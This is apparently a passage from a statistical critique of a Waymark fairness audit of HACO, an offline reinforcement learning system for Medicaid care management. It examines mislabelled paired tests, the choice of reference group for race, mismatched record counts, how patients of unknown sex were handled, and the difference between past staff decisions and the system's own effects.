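Fitzmaurice and colleagues also give a rule for comparing two estimates when their correlation is unknown. The lower limit of the difference is the first estimate's lower limit minus the second's upper limit, and the upper limit is the first's upper limit minus the second's lower limit. For men compared with women, this gives −0.0147 to −0.0063. The interval excludes zero, so the finding of a gap doesn't depend on assuming that the two groups' errors are unrelated.

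### Tests called paired

Basu and colleagues describe their p-values as "paired", but nothing links a particular man's episode to a particular woman's. The tests appear to have treated the groups as independent, because the recalculation above assumes independence and comes close to all the published p-values for age. If the groups' averages had a correlation of 0.5, the p-value for the over-65s would be about 0.05 instead of 0.086.

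The table also tests each reference group against itself, which provides a second clue. A paired test would give a gap of exactly zero in every resample and a p-value of 1, but the published p-values are 0.958, 0.980 and 0.988. A program would produce values like these if it drew two separate resamples of the same group each time. The gap would then fall above and below zero about equally often, and a split of 479 to 521 in 1,000 resamples gives a p-value of 0.958.

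The wrong name does not change the p-values, but readers could wrongly think the researchers had matched patients on illness or age before comparing them.

The same team did make a paired comparison in *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2025). They estimated how two new sets of recommendations would perform on the same 2,000 episodes, so each episode has a result under both. They inferred that overall performance did not differ significantly because the two intervals overlapped. Requiring intervals not to overlap is too strict a test for a difference between separate groups, and it is stricter still for paired results.

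### Changing the reference for race

"Other" was the reference group for race because it was the largest category, by 1,559 records out of about 266,000. If 780 of the records labelled "Other" had been labelled White instead, White patients would have been the reference group. The table shows how much the results depend on which group is the reference.

| Group | Gap from Other | Gap from White |
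|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.0680 (0.0637 to 0.0723) | 0.0262 (0.0221 to 0.0303) |
| White | 0.0418 (0.0381 to 0.0455) | reference |
| Asian | 0.0196 (0.0122 to 0.0270) | −0.0222 (−0.0295 to −0.0149) |
| Hispanic | 0.0128 (0.0059 to 0.0197) | −0.0290 (−0.0358 to −0.0222) |
| Other | reference | −0.0418 (−0.0455 to −0.0381) |

Every group looks better off when compared with the Other category. Asian patients had 22 more adverse events per 1,000 episodes than White patients, Hispanic patients had 29 more, and patients in the Other category had 42 more. Someone scanning the published p-values for groups that the programme serves badly would not find any of these three, because Asian and Hispanic patients appear only as better off than the reference group, and the Other category is the reference group.

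Black patients had the fewest adverse events under either choice, but this does not establish that they were healthier or received better care. The log counts emergency visits and admissions, so a sick patient who stays away from hospital looks the same as a healthy one.

Other is also a poor reference because it's unclear who is in it. *Taking action to advance the study of race and ethnicity*, a guide for researchers on the Women's Health Initiative, a large American health study, argues that combining all remaining groups for comparison has no valid scientific rationale. In this audit, the category may consist largely of people whose race wasn't recorded. Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information*, cite an estimate that roughly one in five Medicaid beneficiaries have no race or ethnicity on file. The audit's racial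 categories add up to the same number of records as its age bands, so it apparently kept such people. A fifth of the records would be about 53,000, more than half of Other.

Waymark's other studies give further reason for doubt. *Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations* (Basu, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2025) listed 68.7% of 3,175 Waymark patients in Virginia and Washington State under "other or multiple races". In a later Waymark study of 9,266 patients in Washington State, at most 17% could have belonged to such a category. The populations differ, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

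Such errors can change the results. Ouyang and colleagues linked the health records of 5.86 million patients to census data. The health records lacked race and ethnicity for 19.3% of patients and disagreed with the census for another 8.0%. These problems affected the estimated differences between groups for all 50 health outcomes studied, particularly for smaller groups.

### Counts that don't match

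The age bands contain 266,459 records and the racial categories 266,465, but the two sexes add up to 168,126, the number of patients. Multiplying each group's count by its mean return gives the implied number of adverse events.

| Attribute | Total records | Implied adverse events | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 266,459 | about 50,340 | −0.189 |
| Race | 266,465 | about 50,340 | −0.189 |
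| Sex | 168,126 | about 31,750 | −0.189 |

The full log has about 50,460 events (1.82% of 2,772,392 decisions), so the age and race rows account for nearly all of them and the sex rows miss more than a third. But the average return is the same for all three attributes. The researchers most likely calculated the results for men and women from all of the roughly 266,000 episodes and then printed the number of patients beside them.

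The intervals support this. Multiplying a group's standard error by the square root of its size gives the standard deviation of its returns, which is between 0.38 and 0.42 for every age band and racial category. The printed counts give 0.30 for women and 0.32 for men. If the true counts are 1.58 times as large, the standard deviations become 0.38 and 0.40, in line with the other groups. The gap of −0.0104 and its interval would then be correct, and only the printed counts would be wrong.

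The mismatch also shows that the log has about 1.58 records per patient. Either many patients had several episodes, or the step that merged in demographic data duplicated some records. Either way, the records are not independent, so a bootstrap that resamples episodes makes the intervals too narrow. Basu and colleagues resampled whole patients for this reason in the study of 3,175 patients.

If every patient had 1.58 records with identical results, the standard errors would be 26% larger, which is a rough upper limit on the effect. The interval for men against women would widen to between −0.0142 and −0.0066, and the p-value for the over-65s would rise from 0.085 to 0.17. The effect could be larger if a few patients supplied many records each. Settling this requires the data, which Waymark can't share publicly.

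A further problem affects only the comparison by sex. The researchers counted patients of unknown sex as male, which they call "a conservative imputation". It would be conservative if it could only shrink the gap, but it can also create one. If 31% of the records labelled male belonged to people of unknown sex, and their average return was the same as that of the Other racial category, the remaining men would have the same average as women, and the unknown patients would account for the whole gap. If the unknown patients instead had fewer adverse events than the known men, the true gap would be larger than the published one. The paper does not give the number of unknown patients, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth. Reporting these patients in a separate row would have avoided the problem.

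### Past practice, not the new system

The table almost certainly describes what happened to patients while Waymark's staff made the decisions, although the abstract's reference to differences in "estimated value" between groups suggests that it evaluates HACO. The log records choices made under an "unknown behavior policy", meaning whatever rules and habits the staff followed, and the number of events implied by the table matches the number observed in the log. In the companion paper, Basu and colleagues define subgroup returns as the "sum of observed rewards per episode".

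So the gaps between racial groups existed before HACO recommended anything. They matter because a system that learns from these decisions may preserve whatever caused the gaps. But HACO could also widen or narrow them, and the table can't show whether it does. In a separate chart, the researchers compare the first model's predicted risk with observed risk for each group. An audit of HACO would build on that by also comparing, for each group, how often the threshold rules out decisions and which actions the system recommends.

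Even as a description of past practice, the returns are not fully comparable between groups, because a return adds up all the events in an episode, so longer episodes have lower returns. If everyone had the same 1.82% risk per decision, White patients' average return of −0.1765 would correspond to episodes of 9.7 decisions, and the Other category's −0.2183 to episodes of 12. A difference of little more than two decisions per episode could therefore produce the entire gap. Episodes in the log average about 10.4 decisions, so a difference of that size is quite possible.

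Estimating each group's results under the new system is hard because it depends on how well a model can predict the effects of actions that staff didn't take. The companion paper makes such estimates for two related systems and gets −0.206 for Other and −0.127 for White patients, much like the historical pattern. Using what appears to be the same log, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning and Inference-Time Deliberation for Efficiency-First Offline Reinforcement Learning*, estimated a return of practically zero for their preferred system. Taken literally, this means that changing how staff contact patients would eliminate adverse events, which is hard to believe. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns that a good score on historical data is not evidence that a system will improve care.

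A study of a system in use provides better evidence. In *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026) followed the 9,266 Waymark patients in Washington State after some clinics began ranking patients by how much they were likely to benefit from outreach instead of by risk. Emergency visits and admissions at these clinics fell by 92 per 1,000 member-months relative to the other clinics (one member-month is one person enrolled for one month). Counting events per month also avoids the problem of episodes having different lengths. But clinics were not assigned at random, so other differences between them could explain part of the result.

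Here too, the subgroup results don't settle whether the effect differed by race, although Sheth and colleagues report that it did not. The reduction was 65 visits for Black patients (interval 15 to 114) and 106 for White patients (interval 74 to 138). If the two estimates are independent, the reduction was 41 visits smaller for Black patients, with an interval from 18 larger to 100 smaller.

### What "descriptive" covers here

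The label is fair because nobody outside the company had a record of a plan for the groups, the metric or the error rate before the researchers saw the data. Readers also can't tell from the table what caused any gap.

After correcting for the number of tests, the audit's five significant results stay significant and the other three stay non-significant. Excluding the three tests that compare a group with itself leaves eight comparisons, so a Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.00625. The weakest of the five results, Hispanic patients against Other, has a recalculated p-value of about 0.0003. Even if every patient had 1.58 identical records, it would be about 0.004. An unplanned search also probably doesn't explain the racial gaps, because age, sex and race are standard groups.

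A table labelled descriptive still has to describe its data correctly. Preregistering the same analysis would not have fixed the other faults: the wrong counts for men and women, the patients of unknown sex labelled male, the undefined reference group and the unequal episodes. Waymark could correct most of these with the data it already holds by printing the number of patients and episodes in every row, listing unknown sex and race separately, and reporting events per member-month.

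Readers also can't tell from the word "descriptive" that the results describe staff decisions rather than HACO's. Basu and colleagues recommend routinely monitoring subgroup results, which would eventually supply the missing results for HACO's decisions. But their later paper on test-time learning had to leave out its subgroup tables because removing identifying details from the data had changed every patient's group to "unknown".
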